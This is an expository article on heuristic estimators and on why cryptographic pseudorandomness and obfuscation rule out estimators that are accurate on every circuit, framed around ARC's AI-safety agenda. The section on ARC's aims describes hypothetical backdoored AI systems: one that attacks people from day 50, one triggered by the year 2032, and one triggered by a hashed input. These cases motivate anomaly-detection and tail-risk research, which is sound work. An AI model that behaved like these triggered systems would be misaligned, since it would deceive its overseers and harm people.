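# Cryptographic pseudorandomness as an obstacle to general heuristic estimators

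## What heuristic estimators are and what cryptography assumes

A heuristic estimator is a program that gives a best guess of a quantity that is impractical to compute exactly, such as how often a circuit or a neural network outputs 1 on random inputs. Mathematicians and physicists often make such guesses informally. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a program could make them by fixed rules. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical research on keeping advanced AI systems in line with what people intend. They hoped such a program could eventually predict how a trained network behaves on untested inputs.

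Cryptography gives a serious reason to doubt that a fully general estimator of this kind can exist. Cryptographers design programs whose outputs pass every efficient test for randomness even though a short rule produces them. If no efficient procedure can detect the rule, an efficient estimator presumably cannot take it into account. How much this rules out depends on exactly what an estimator has to do and what cryptographers assume.

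### Guessing by default

A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, takes a formal expression X that defines a real number, along with a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ. It must efficiently return a number Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which they describe as a "subjective expected value" of X, even when the set of arguments is empty. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a purported proof and outputs "true", "false" or "not a valid proof", so we learn nothing about the statement until someone supplies a valid proof. The estimator can take many arguments because no single one settles the question. Alice may point out a reason for X to be large and Bob a reason for it to be small, and the estimator has to combine the two.

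The default guess comes from the presumption of independence. When nobody has pointed out a relation between X and Y, the estimator treats them as independent and estimates their product by multiplying the separate estimates. The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to compute, but treating the two events as independent gives an estimate of 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N.

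The same reasoning gives the same answer for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Pointing this out is itself a heuristic argument, and it should reduce the estimate to almost zero. For the twin primes, the known corrections are much smaller. If x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. Without a proof, nobody can rule out a further argument that changes the answer completely. The literature calls heuristic arguments "defeasible" because they are open to revision in this way. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a simpler example, in which treating the digits of π as random leads to the guess that a tenth of them are zeros. Confidence in such a guess comes from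 searching hard for structure without finding any, whereas a proof has to cover every structure that could exist.

### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues use Boolean circuits as their test case. Such a circuit passes its input bits through a fixed sequence of gates, such as AND, OR and XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), and produces one output bit. The task is to estimate P(C), the probability that the circuit C outputs 1 when each input bit is set by a fair coin toss.

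Their worked example has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following wiring reproduces its numbers. Three gates compute OR(z₁, z₂), XOR(z₁, z₃) and OR(z₂, z₃). Each OR gate feeds a separate AND gate, whose other input is the XOR gate's output. A final XOR gate combines the outputs of the two AND gates.

The simplest estimator assumes that the two inputs of every gate are independent. Each OR gate then outputs 1 with probability 3/4, the first XOR gate with probability 1/2, and each AND gate with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of the AND gates does, so the estimate is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), produce a 1.

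The error arises because the two AND gates share an input. Suppose someone points this out to the estimator. Half the time the shared gate is 0, so both AND gates are 0 and the output is 0. The other half of the time, each AND gate copies its OR gate. If the estimator still treats the OR gates as independent, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, and the new estimate is 1/2 × 3/8 = 12/64, or about 0.19. This is much closer, but slightly too low. The remaining error disappears if the estimator is also told that exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1 when the shared gate is 1. The OR gates then differ precisely when z₂ is 0, which happens half the time, so the estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 2/8.

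None of this is necessary with three inputs, since anyone can check all eight cases. A circuit with 300 inputs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is too many to check, and the hope is that a manageable number of such observations would still bring the estimate close to the true value.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant. It should be linear, so that for a fixed set of arguments Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y). It should respect proofs, meaning that if X ≥ 0 can be proved, there should be a corresponding heuristic argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments are added. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the arguments. If nothing in the arguments relates X to Y, the estimate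 of XY should be the product of the two estimates. The conditions about irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody has a general definition of irrelevant arguments or unrelated quantities.

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met every requirement on the list, even though the requirements look modest. Crude candidates fail easily. For example, one estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. If nobody can prove anything about two bits A and B, it assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1, so the estimator is not linear.

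More careful candidates can also give impossible estimates. One such estimator tracks variances and the covariances identified in the arguments, and sets the remaining covariances to zero. Suppose that five quantities each have variance 1 and that each neighbouring pair has covariance 0.9. For the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, the estimated variance is 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. A sensible repair in this case is to guess 0.81 for pairs two apart, 0.729 for pairs three apart and so on, which gives a variance of about 1. The authors did not know whether this repair generalises.

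The list deliberately omits one attractive property, that every new argument brings the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the initial estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can do far more damage. In certain infinite sums with random signs, they can push the estimate as high as they like by pointing out only the positive terms. The paper's main open problem therefore requires robustness. Given a convincing informal argument that X is about μ, it should be possible to write a formal version π such that the estimate stays near μ for every set of arguments that includes π.

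### Deductive and inductive estimates

Nothing so far excludes sampling (Monte Carlo estimation), which means running the program on random inputs and averaging the results. Christiano and colleagues grant that a sampling procedure counts as a heuristic estimator under their definition, and that it is often the more convincing one. If a circuit C outputs 1 on each of a thousand random inputs, P(C) is almost certainly close to 1, and no overlooked consideration can overturn that conclusion.

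They object that the thousand outputs do not show why the circuit behaves as it does. They call sampling inductive because it starts from observed outputs and infers that something about the circuit must be responsible for them. A deductive estimate starts from the circuit's definition and works forward to its outputs, as the calculation for the three-input circuit did. ARC's more recent papers, such as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), call deductive estimates "mechanistic".

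A sum illustrates the difference between deductive and inductive estimators. Let S be the sum of f(x) over 2²⁵⁶ values of x, and suppose that a thousand of the terms are computed and each equals 7. A deductive estimator treats these as a thousand known terms out of 2²⁵⁶, so its estimate of S barely changes. An inductive estimator extrapolates to the remaining terms and estimates S at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. The inductive step is much more powerful here, but unlike the deductive one, it depends on how the thousand terms were chosen.

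Sampling can be made deterministic, so randomness does not distinguish it from deduction. A program can sample at fixed inputs that look random, and cryptographers strongly believe that well-chosen fixed inputs would give accurate averages for every circuit. Such an estimate would explain no more than one from random sampling. Deductive arguments can also fail to explain. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit one at a time is a deductive argument, but a terrible one, because the length of the check is as remarkable as the fact it was supposed to explain. The authors tentatively suggest that a good explanation should be short relative to the surprise it removes, but they say they cannot define the deductive class formally.

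Sampling is also impractical for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas for many circuits a heuristic argument distinguishes them in exponentially less time.

### Why ARC wants such a tool

Developers mostly learn what a neural network does by running it on many examples. They learn little this way about failures too rare to appear in testing, or about whether the network reached a correct answer for the right reason. ARC hopes to use heuristic estimators on both problems.

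The first is low probability estimation. *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, describes an AI agent, a detector that recognises catastrophic actions, and enough computing power to run both on 10,000 inputs. The goal is to estimate how likely the agent is to do something catastrophic on a random input. If the true probability is one in a million, 10,000 runs will turn up nothing about 99% of the time, and the tester learns only that the risk is probably not much above one in several thousand. An estimator that uses the network's weights could work without any observed failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that such rare failures matter because they can become common once conditions change, and gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

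The usual alternative is to search for bad inputs and train the model not to fail on them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks instead for methods that do not depend on finding such an input. The practical evidence so far is modest. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that a method inspired by heuristic arguments beat plain sampling on small language models but did not beat methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare behaviour.

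The other use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which *ARC's research agenda*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, describes as flagging "correct-looking outputs produced by the wrong mechanism". For example, a model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person either because a smiling person will be in the room or because someone will tamper with the camera. The outputs are identical, so sampling them cannot distinguish the two cases. This is why Christiano and colleagues say that the application needs a deductive estimator.

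In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Xu gave a cruder example. An AI system checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and attacks people from day 50 on. Its developers train it only up to day 40. Any argument that explains its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the date check always gave the same result. On day 50 that fact stops being true, and a detector could raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the system was about to do.

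Harmless things can also be new, such as a calendar year that never appeared in the training data. Filan objected that a description of the mechanism abstract enough to allow ordinary novelty may also cover a system that behaves as intended until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection". The difficulty is deciding what should count as the same mechanism, and it would remain even if cryptography posed no obstacle.

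The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a later, more specific version of the plan, in which developers watch for structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower the estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, Christiano rests the approach on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was, and he puts the odds of that at "less than 50-50". Cryptography bears most directly on the second bet, because a cryptographic design has a good explanation that its designer has made infeasible to find.

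### The cryptographic ingredients

Here, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over every such power.

A function f is **one-way** if it is easy to compute but, given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces f(x). Multiplication of primes is a familiar candidate. Multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, and factoring 10,403 takes only slightly longer. With thousand-bit primes, multiplying is still fast, but nobody has published a feasible way to recover the factors on an ordinary computer.

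Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although virtually all of modern cryptography needs them, as Bogdanov and Rosen note in their survey *Pseudorandom Functions*. A proof would also settle a question open since the 1970s by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems can't be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. Belief in one-way functions therefore rests on decades of failed attempts to invert the candidates. A large quantum computer could efficiently invert candidates based on factoring integers, but no comparable attack is known on several candidates based on the geometry of high-dimensional lattices.

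**Hard-core bits.** A one-way function may still leak a lot about its input. For example, if the function multiplies two large primes, the last binary digit of each prime is known to be 1, because every large prime is odd. A hard-core bit is a bit of information about x that no efficient algorithm can guess from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 how to get one from any one-way function. Their construction publishes f(x) together with a random string r of the same length as x, and the hard-core bit is the parity of the bits of x that r marks with a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, then r marks the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so the hard-core bit is 1. This is a theorem, so hard-core bits require no assumption beyond the one-way function.

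A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. A simple way to gain one bit is to take a one-way function f that permutes the n-bit strings and output f(x) followed by a hard-core bit of x. Repeating this construction gives longer outputs. These outputs are statistically very far from random. For example, a generator that turns 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. The security claim is only that no efficient test can detect this.

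Pseudorandom functions extend pseudorandomness from a string to a table of values. Anyone who holds a secret key can compute the function at any point, and anyone without it cannot efficiently tell the function from one filled in by coin tosses, even after asking for values at points of their choosing. Alan Turing once claimed to have a small program on a Manchester computer that turned one sixteen-digit number into another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for numbers they had not tried. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali constructed pseudorandom functions in 1984 from a generator that doubles the length of its seed. For each bit of the input, they apply the generator, keep the left half of its output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and use that half as the next seed. Bogdanov and Rosen report that pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions both exist if and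 only if one-way functions do.

**Hash functions.** A cryptographic hash function turns an input of almost any length into a short fixed-length string. SHA-256, the most widely used, outputs 256 bits, and changing one letter of a document changes about half of them. Users rely on nobody being able to find an input with a given output, or two inputs with the same output, although such pairs must exist because there are more inputs than outputs. The only evidence that SHA-256 is secure is that specialists have attacked it since 2001 without finding a collision in the full function. This doesn't guarantee that it will stay secure, since SHA-1, an earlier standard, lasted more than twenty years before researchers published a collision in 2017. Some other hash functions have proofs linking their security to a mathematical problem, but researchers do not know how to derive collision resistance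 from one-way functions alone.

An obfuscator rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing the function it computes. **Indistinguishability obfuscation** guarantees only that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart. For example, the XOR of two bits can be written as (z₁ AND NOT z₂) OR (NOT z₁ AND z₂), or as (z₁ OR z₂) AND (NOT z₁ OR NOT z₂). Both circuits use five gates, so no efficient algorithm should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. Obfuscation doesn't affect estimates based on sampling, because the outputs stay the same, but it makes estimation much harder for methods that rely on the circuit's structure.

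This is the most demanding item on the list, and for years the proposed constructions relied on new assumptions that other cryptographers kept breaking. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction based on better-studied assumptions. These are that systems of noisy linear equations are hard to solve, that certain problems on elliptic curves are hard, and that pseudorandom generators of an extremely simple form exist. All three assumptions remain unproven, and a large quantum computer would break the one about elliptic curves. The construction is far too slow to use, but that matters little for an argument about what is possible in principle.

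### Which programs an estimator has to handle

A claim about estimators can concern three different collections of programs. In the worst case, the estimator has to work on every program, including one that a cryptographer built to defeat it. In the average case, the program comes from a stated distribution. For example, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies simple neural networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The third collection is naturally arising cases, which are the networks that ordinary training produces. These are the ones that matter for safety, and they are the hardest to reason about because nobody can write down their distribution.

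Cryptographic hardness is an average-case notion, as it concerns a random input or key. But the average is over a family of programs that a designer chose because they are hard to analyse. One such family is enough to refute a claim about all programs, though it does not show that a network with random weights is hard to analyse, or that training ever produces anything similar. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has nonetheless wanted its explanations to work in the worst case. It writes that this requires every possible behaviour to be explainable, and it accepts that counterexamples could prevent this.

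## The case that cryptography rules out accurate estimates for every program

There are several arguments that no estimator can be accurate on every program. They differ in what the estimator has to estimate and in how strong their cryptographic assumptions are. In each, the correct estimate depends on a property that no efficient algorithm can detect.

### A bit that looks like a coin toss

A one-way permutation is a one-way function f that rearranges the n-bit strings, so every string y equals f(x) for exactly one x. Let B(x) be a hard-core bit of x. Someone picks x at random and publishes y = f(x). Let X = B(x), which is either 0 or 1 and is completely determined by y. The estimator receives f and y and has to return a number close to X.

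A small example uses powers of 2 modulo 11. As x runs from 1 to 10, the remainder y when 2ˣ is divided by 11 takes the values 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each number from 1 to 10 appears once. The bit is 1 if x is in the upper half of its range, from 6 to 10, and 0 otherwise. If y = 9, then x = 6 and the bit is 1. If y = 5, then x = 4 and the bit is 0.

Anyone can look up the answer when there are only ten values, but nobody has published a feasible method for an ordinary computer when the prime is well chosen and several thousand bits long. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proved in the 1980s that guessing this particular bit noticeably better than chance is as hard as finding the whole exponent. The choice of bit matters because some bits are easy to compute. For example, x is even exactly when y is a perfect square modulo the prime, which a fast test can check.

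An estimator that always answers 1/2 is off by 1/2 every time, so its mean squared error is 1/4. Kosoy (2016) proved in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* that no efficient estimator can reduce this error by more than a negligible amount.

The proof turns any better estimator into a method for guessing the bit. Let p be the estimate for a given y, replaced by the nearer of 0 and 1 if it falls outside that range, which can only reduce the error. The method guesses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the true bit X is 1, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if X is 0, it is wrong with probability p. Both equal |p − X|, so the overall chance of a wrong guess is the average of |p − X|.

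An average is never larger than the square root of the average square. So if the mean squared error is 1/4 − δ, the guess is wrong with probability at most √(1/4 − δ) ≤ 1/2 − δ, and right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. No efficient algorithm can guess a hard-core bit with a noticeable advantage, so δ must be negligible.

For example, an estimator with a mean squared error of 0.24 would lead to correct guesses at least 51% of the time. For the Goldreich–Levin bit, even this small advantage would be a complete break, because the Goldreich–Levin theorem converts any such steady advantage into an algorithm that inverts f.

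For most hard questions, simple checks can improve an estimate, but for a hard-core bit, no efficient check gives a useful reason to move away from 1/2. Kosoy's opening example of a hard question is whether 7,614,829 is prime (it is 271 × 28,099). Someone who cannot factor the number in their head can start from the share of numbers of that size that are prime, about 6%, and raise the estimate to about 22% after noticing that it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5.

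The argument requires f to be one-to-one, because otherwise y could come from two strings with different bits, and X would not be well defined. Cryptographers do not know how to build a one-way permutation from an arbitrary one-way function. However, Moni Naor published a scheme in 1991 for committing to a bit without revealing it, and applying the argument to his scheme gives the same bound from any one-way function.

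### Zero or one in 2¹²⁸

The same difficulty arises with P(C), the probability that a circuit C outputs 1 on a random input. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n bits. For any 2n-bit string y, let C_y be the circuit that takes a seed s and outputs 1 if G(s) = y. Then P(C_y) is the fraction of seeds that produce y.

Suppose first that y is a random string of 2n bits. There are 2²ⁿ such strings and at most 2ⁿ are outputs of G, so the chance that some seed produces y is at most 2⁻ⁿ. P(C_y) is therefore almost always exactly 0. Now suppose instead that someone chose a seed s and published y = G(s). At least one of the 2ⁿ seeds produces y, so P(C_y) is at least 2⁻ⁿ.

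If an efficient estimator were always within a factor of two of the truth, its estimate for C_y would be 0 for nearly every random string y and at least half of 2⁻ⁿ for every output y of G. Checking whether the estimate is 0 would then efficiently distinguish outputs of G from random strings. By definition, no efficient test can do this for a pseudorandom generator, so no such estimator exists if G is pseudorandom.

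This argument shows that the errors are more than occasional. For any cutoff, the estimates must exceed it for almost the same share of random strings as of G's outputs, since a noticeable difference would itself be a test that tells the two apart. So if a coin toss decides whether y is random or an output of G, nobody can use the estimates to tell which it is correctly much more than half the time.

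For n = 128, one candidate for G uses AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. G treats the seed as the key, encrypts two fixed 128-bit blocks, and joins the results into 256 bits. The resulting C_y has fewer than a hundred thousand gates. P(C_y) is 0 for almost every random y, but at least 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, when y came from a seed. A machine that tried a billion billion seeds per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all, and the best published attack on AES-128 is only a few times faster than trying every key.

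An estimator that relies on the presumption of independence would treat the 256 output bits of G as fair coin tosses. Each matches the corresponding bit of y with probability 1/2, so the estimator would return 2⁻²⁵⁶ for every y. This is the average of P(C_y) over all possible strings, because each seed produces one string and there are 2²⁵⁶ strings. But it is too low by a factor of at least 2¹²⁸ for every string that came from a seed. Giving the estimator the seed removes the error, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the seed from y.

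### An obfuscated circuit that always outputs 1

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues use a different construction to show how proofs differ from sampling. Obfuscating a circuit does not affect sampling, but they argue that efficiently proving that an obfuscated circuit always outputs 1 would require undoing the obfuscation. Their sketch depends on several conditions that it does not state explicitly.

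Let C be a circuit with m input bits that outputs 1 on every input. Let g be a one-way permutation on strings of m + 1 bits. Someone picks a random string w, computes t = g(w), and builds a second circuit, C′. This circuit puts a 0 in front of its input z and applies g. It outputs 0 if the result is t and 1 otherwise.

If the first bit of w is 1, no string beginning with 0 produces t, because only w does. C′ then outputs 1 on every input, as C does. If the first bit of w is 0, C′ outputs 0 on exactly one input, the remaining m bits of w.

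The next step is to add idle gates to C until it is the same size as C′, and then obfuscate both. The argument compares three obfuscated circuits:

1. Obfuscated C looks the same as obfuscated C′ when w begins with 1. This follows from the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, because the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function.
2. Obfuscated C′ looks the same whether w begins with 1 or 0. Anyone who knows t can build C′ and obfuscate it, so an algorithm that could tell the difference would also reveal the first bit of w from t.

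Therefore, no efficient algorithm can distinguish an obfuscated circuit that always outputs 1 from one that outputs 0 on a single hidden input. Suppose an efficient algorithm could often find a proof that a circuit of the first kind always outputs 1. We could then distinguish the two kinds by running this algorithm on an obfuscated circuit and checking any proof it returned, because no valid proof exists for the second kind. So no such algorithm exists.

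The footnote assumes only that g is one-way, and it uses the all-zeros string as the target. If g is not a permutation, many inputs or none may map to the target, and the division into two cases fails. The target must also be random because one-wayness concerns random outputs, and a function can be one-way even if everyone knows which input produces all zeros.

The first bit of w also has to be hard-core. A one-way permutation could copy its first input bit into its output, and then anyone who saw t would know which case they were in. The Goldreich–Levin theorem turns any one-way permutation into one with a hard-core bit, and relabelling the inputs puts that bit first.

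The result concerns finding a proof, and a short one can still exist. The person who ran the obfuscator can usually write one by revealing C and the random bits the obfuscator used, showing that C always outputs 1, and citing a proof that the obfuscator never changes the function it receives. A checker can rerun the obfuscator to confirm that it produces the circuit in question. An exhaustive proof that goes through all 2ᵐ inputs also always exists.

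The argument limits estimators as well as proof-finders, but the error it forces in their estimates is tiny. P(C) is 1 for the first circuit and 1 − 2⁻ᵐ for the one with the hidden 0. An efficient estimator has to treat the two circuits alike, so its estimate must be slightly wrong for at least one of them.

This version also assumes the most. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) needs its assumptions to hold even against subexponential attacks, which may run for longer than any fixed power of the key length. If the assumptions hold only against polynomial-time attacks, the proof yields a form of encryption whose keys reveal chosen functions of a message, but does not yield obfuscation.

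A stronger kind of obfuscation, called virtual black-box obfuscation, would lead to a much broader conclusion. Anyone who holds a program obfuscated this way can learn only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice, so an estimator that read the obfuscated circuit would have no real advantage over one that sampled it. But Boaz Barak and colleagues showed in 2001 that some contrived programs cannot be obfuscated this way.

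*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extended the impossibility result to less contrived programs. It showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, no family of pseudorandom functions has virtual black-box obfuscation that stays secure when the attacker holds certain extra information. Like the substitution above, the proof replaces a program with one that differs only at a value that almost certainly no input can produce, so the two compute the same function and their obfuscated forms are hard to tell apart.

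We therefore cannot claim that obfuscation always reduces an estimator to sampling. Bitansky and colleagues note that the weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation, still hides anything that any other obfuscator can hide.

### What was already impossible

Accurate estimation on every circuit is hard even without cryptographic assumptions. Deciding whether some input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. An estimate of P(C) with a relative error below 100% is zero exactly when P(C) is zero. An efficient estimator this accurate on every circuit would therefore solve the problem and show that P = NP.

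Computing P(C) exactly appears to be even harder. It requires counting the inputs that produce a 1, which is a complete problem for #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that anyone who could solve NP problems efficiently could also approximate such counts to within a small relative error, but nobody knows how to get the exact count this way.

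Christiano and colleagues consider a network of one-way links, each with a numerical weight. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every point once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its links. Deciding whether any such cycle has a nonzero weight is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP problem. If weights can be negative, even finding the sign of the total over all cycles is #P-hard. They still estimate the total. There are (n − 1)! possible cycles through n points, so their first estimate is (n − 1)! times the nth power of the average link weight.

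These worst-case results imply that if P ≠ NP, every efficient estimator fails on some circuits, but those circuits could be so rare that nobody would ever come across one. A problem can be unsolvable in general and still be easy on almost all inputs. For example, no algorithm solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, for all programs. Yet Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed in 2006 that, for one standard type of Turing machine, an algorithm gives the right answer on almost all machines. Most of these machines run off the end of their tape before doing anything complicated.

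Cryptography closes this gap by providing a way to generate hard cases with known answers, which an NP-hardness proof does not. Someone who wants to test an estimator can choose a thousand seeds, compute y from each, and mix the results with a thousand random strings. The tester knows that the circuits built from seeds have P(C_y) of at least 2⁻ⁿ and can be practically certain that the others have P(C_y) = 0, but the estimator cannot distinguish the two groups.

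In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard, and *The Observer World* (2026) restates them. Comparing what an estimator could do in each world is the easiest way to see how NP-hardness differs from cryptographic hardness.

| World | What is hard | What it means for estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, so no NP problem is hard | An efficient estimator could achieve a small relative error on every circuit |
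| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but not on average | An efficient test for P(C) = 0 could be right on nearly all circuits that anyone could efficiently generate |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | People could generate hard circuits, but not along with their answers |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | The pseudorandom generator argument works |
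| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | The generator argument works, and the obfuscation argument does too if obfuscation exists |

Nobody has proved which of these worlds we live in, but cryptography in practice assumes it is one of the last two. Anyone who trusts encrypted communication already relies on this assumption, which rules out an estimator that is accurate on every program.

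### What sampling still achieves

Sampling can still estimate P(C) to within 0.01 for every circuit. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if N independent samples each lie between 0 and 1, their average misses the true mean by ε or more with probability at most 2exp(−2Nε²). For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound requires N to be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes about 72,500. The bound doesn't depend on the circuit's size or number of inputs, so an obfuscated circuit needs no more samples than any other.

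This guarantee covers additive error, the difference between the estimate and the true value. Controlling relative error, which is that difference divided by the true value, takes many more samples when the true value is small. Estimating a small probability p to within 10% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 384/p samples. That is about 384 million samples for a probability of one in a million, and about 10⁴¹ for a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸.

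In the generator example, an estimator that always returns 0 is within 0.01 of the truth for practically every y. Even when y came from a seed, P(C_y) is only about 2⁻¹²⁸, so the additive error is tiny. The estimate is still useless for deciding whether a seed exists.

When payoffs can be large, achieving a small additive error is just as hard. Suppose a program pays 2¹²⁸ when G(s) = y and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0 for almost every random y, and at least 1 for every y that came from a seed. An estimate within 0.4 of the truth would distinguish the two cases and break the generator. Hoeffding's bound doesn't help, because the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the range of outputs. For a program that pays between zero and a billion dollars, the bound requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate the average to within a dollar.

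The hard-core bit is difficult to estimate for a similar reason. It equals the number of strings x for which f(x) = y and B(x) = 1, and at most one string meets both conditions. The average over all 2ⁿ strings is therefore either 0 or 2⁻ⁿ, and it must be multiplied by 2ⁿ to recover the bit. Sampling other values of y does not help either, because it only shows that about half of the bits are 1, which again gives the guess of 1/2.

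Cryptography therefore obstructs accurate estimates of rare events, very large payoffs and single hidden values, but not of ordinary averages. Rare events matter most to ARC. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton cites hash functions as theoretical cases where searching for inputs that trigger a failure does not work. For example, a model could misbehave only when part of its input hashes to a particular value. Testers could not feasibly find such an input, but whoever planted the trigger could use it at will.

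The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not claim to avoid this limit for arbitrary programs. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC can only hope to match sampling in the fully general case, but expects to do substantially better on trained networks.

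## The reply that an estimator should be reasonable, not always accurate

In the impossibility results, an estimate's error is its distance from the true value. One reply is that this is the wrong standard for a program with limited time. If no efficient procedure can predict a bit better than chance, such a program should give it probability 1/2. That estimate is off by 1/2 whether the bit is 0 or 1, but on this view the error is not a defect.

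We already judge guesses by whether they are reasonable when information is missing. Suppose someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it. A person who knows only this procedure should say that the chance of heads is 1/2. A person who knows p should say p, and a person who saw the coin land should say 0 or 1. Each answer is right given what that person knows.

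*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain what a heuristic estimator should do, with computations in place of observations. Its mathematical example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is computed, the sensible guess for each is 4.5, which gives a total of 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true value, 78. The first estimate was reasonable even though it was off by 12, which is about the error one would expect for twenty random digits.

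Kosoy argues more generally that classical probability theory treats all uncertainty as missing information. Someone who reads a number on a licence plate has all the information needed to determine whether it is prime, so the classical probability that it is prime is either 0 or 1. But people who can't do the calculation are still uncertain, and they can handle that uncertainty well or badly.

The estimator's task also supports the reply, because an estimator has to take account of the arguments it receives but does not have to find its own. Similarly, a proof checker is not faulty just because proofs are hard to find. The 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues accordingly asks for coherent estimates but says that they "need not be calibrated", and none of its six requirements mentions accuracy.

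### Does any input hash to all zeros?

The 2022 paper applies this kind of reasoning to the question of whether SHA-256, the standard hash function, maps any 256-bit input to 256 zeros. Nobody knows the answer, and the 2²⁵⁶ inputs are too many to check.

The estimate uses the presumption of independence three times. Treating the inputs of every operation inside SHA-256 as independent makes essentially every intermediate value uniformly random, so each output bit is 0 with probability 1/2. Treating the 256 output bits as independent gives any particular input a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶ of producing all zeros. Finally, treating different inputs as independent gives the probability that at least one of them succeeds:

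1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

The result barely depends on the length of the hash. The same formula gives 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, for a two-bit hash with four inputs, and 63.3% for an eight-bit hash with 256 inputs. The expected number of successful inputs is exactly 1 in each case, but for the 256-bit hash there is about a 37% chance that none succeed and a 26% chance that two or more do.

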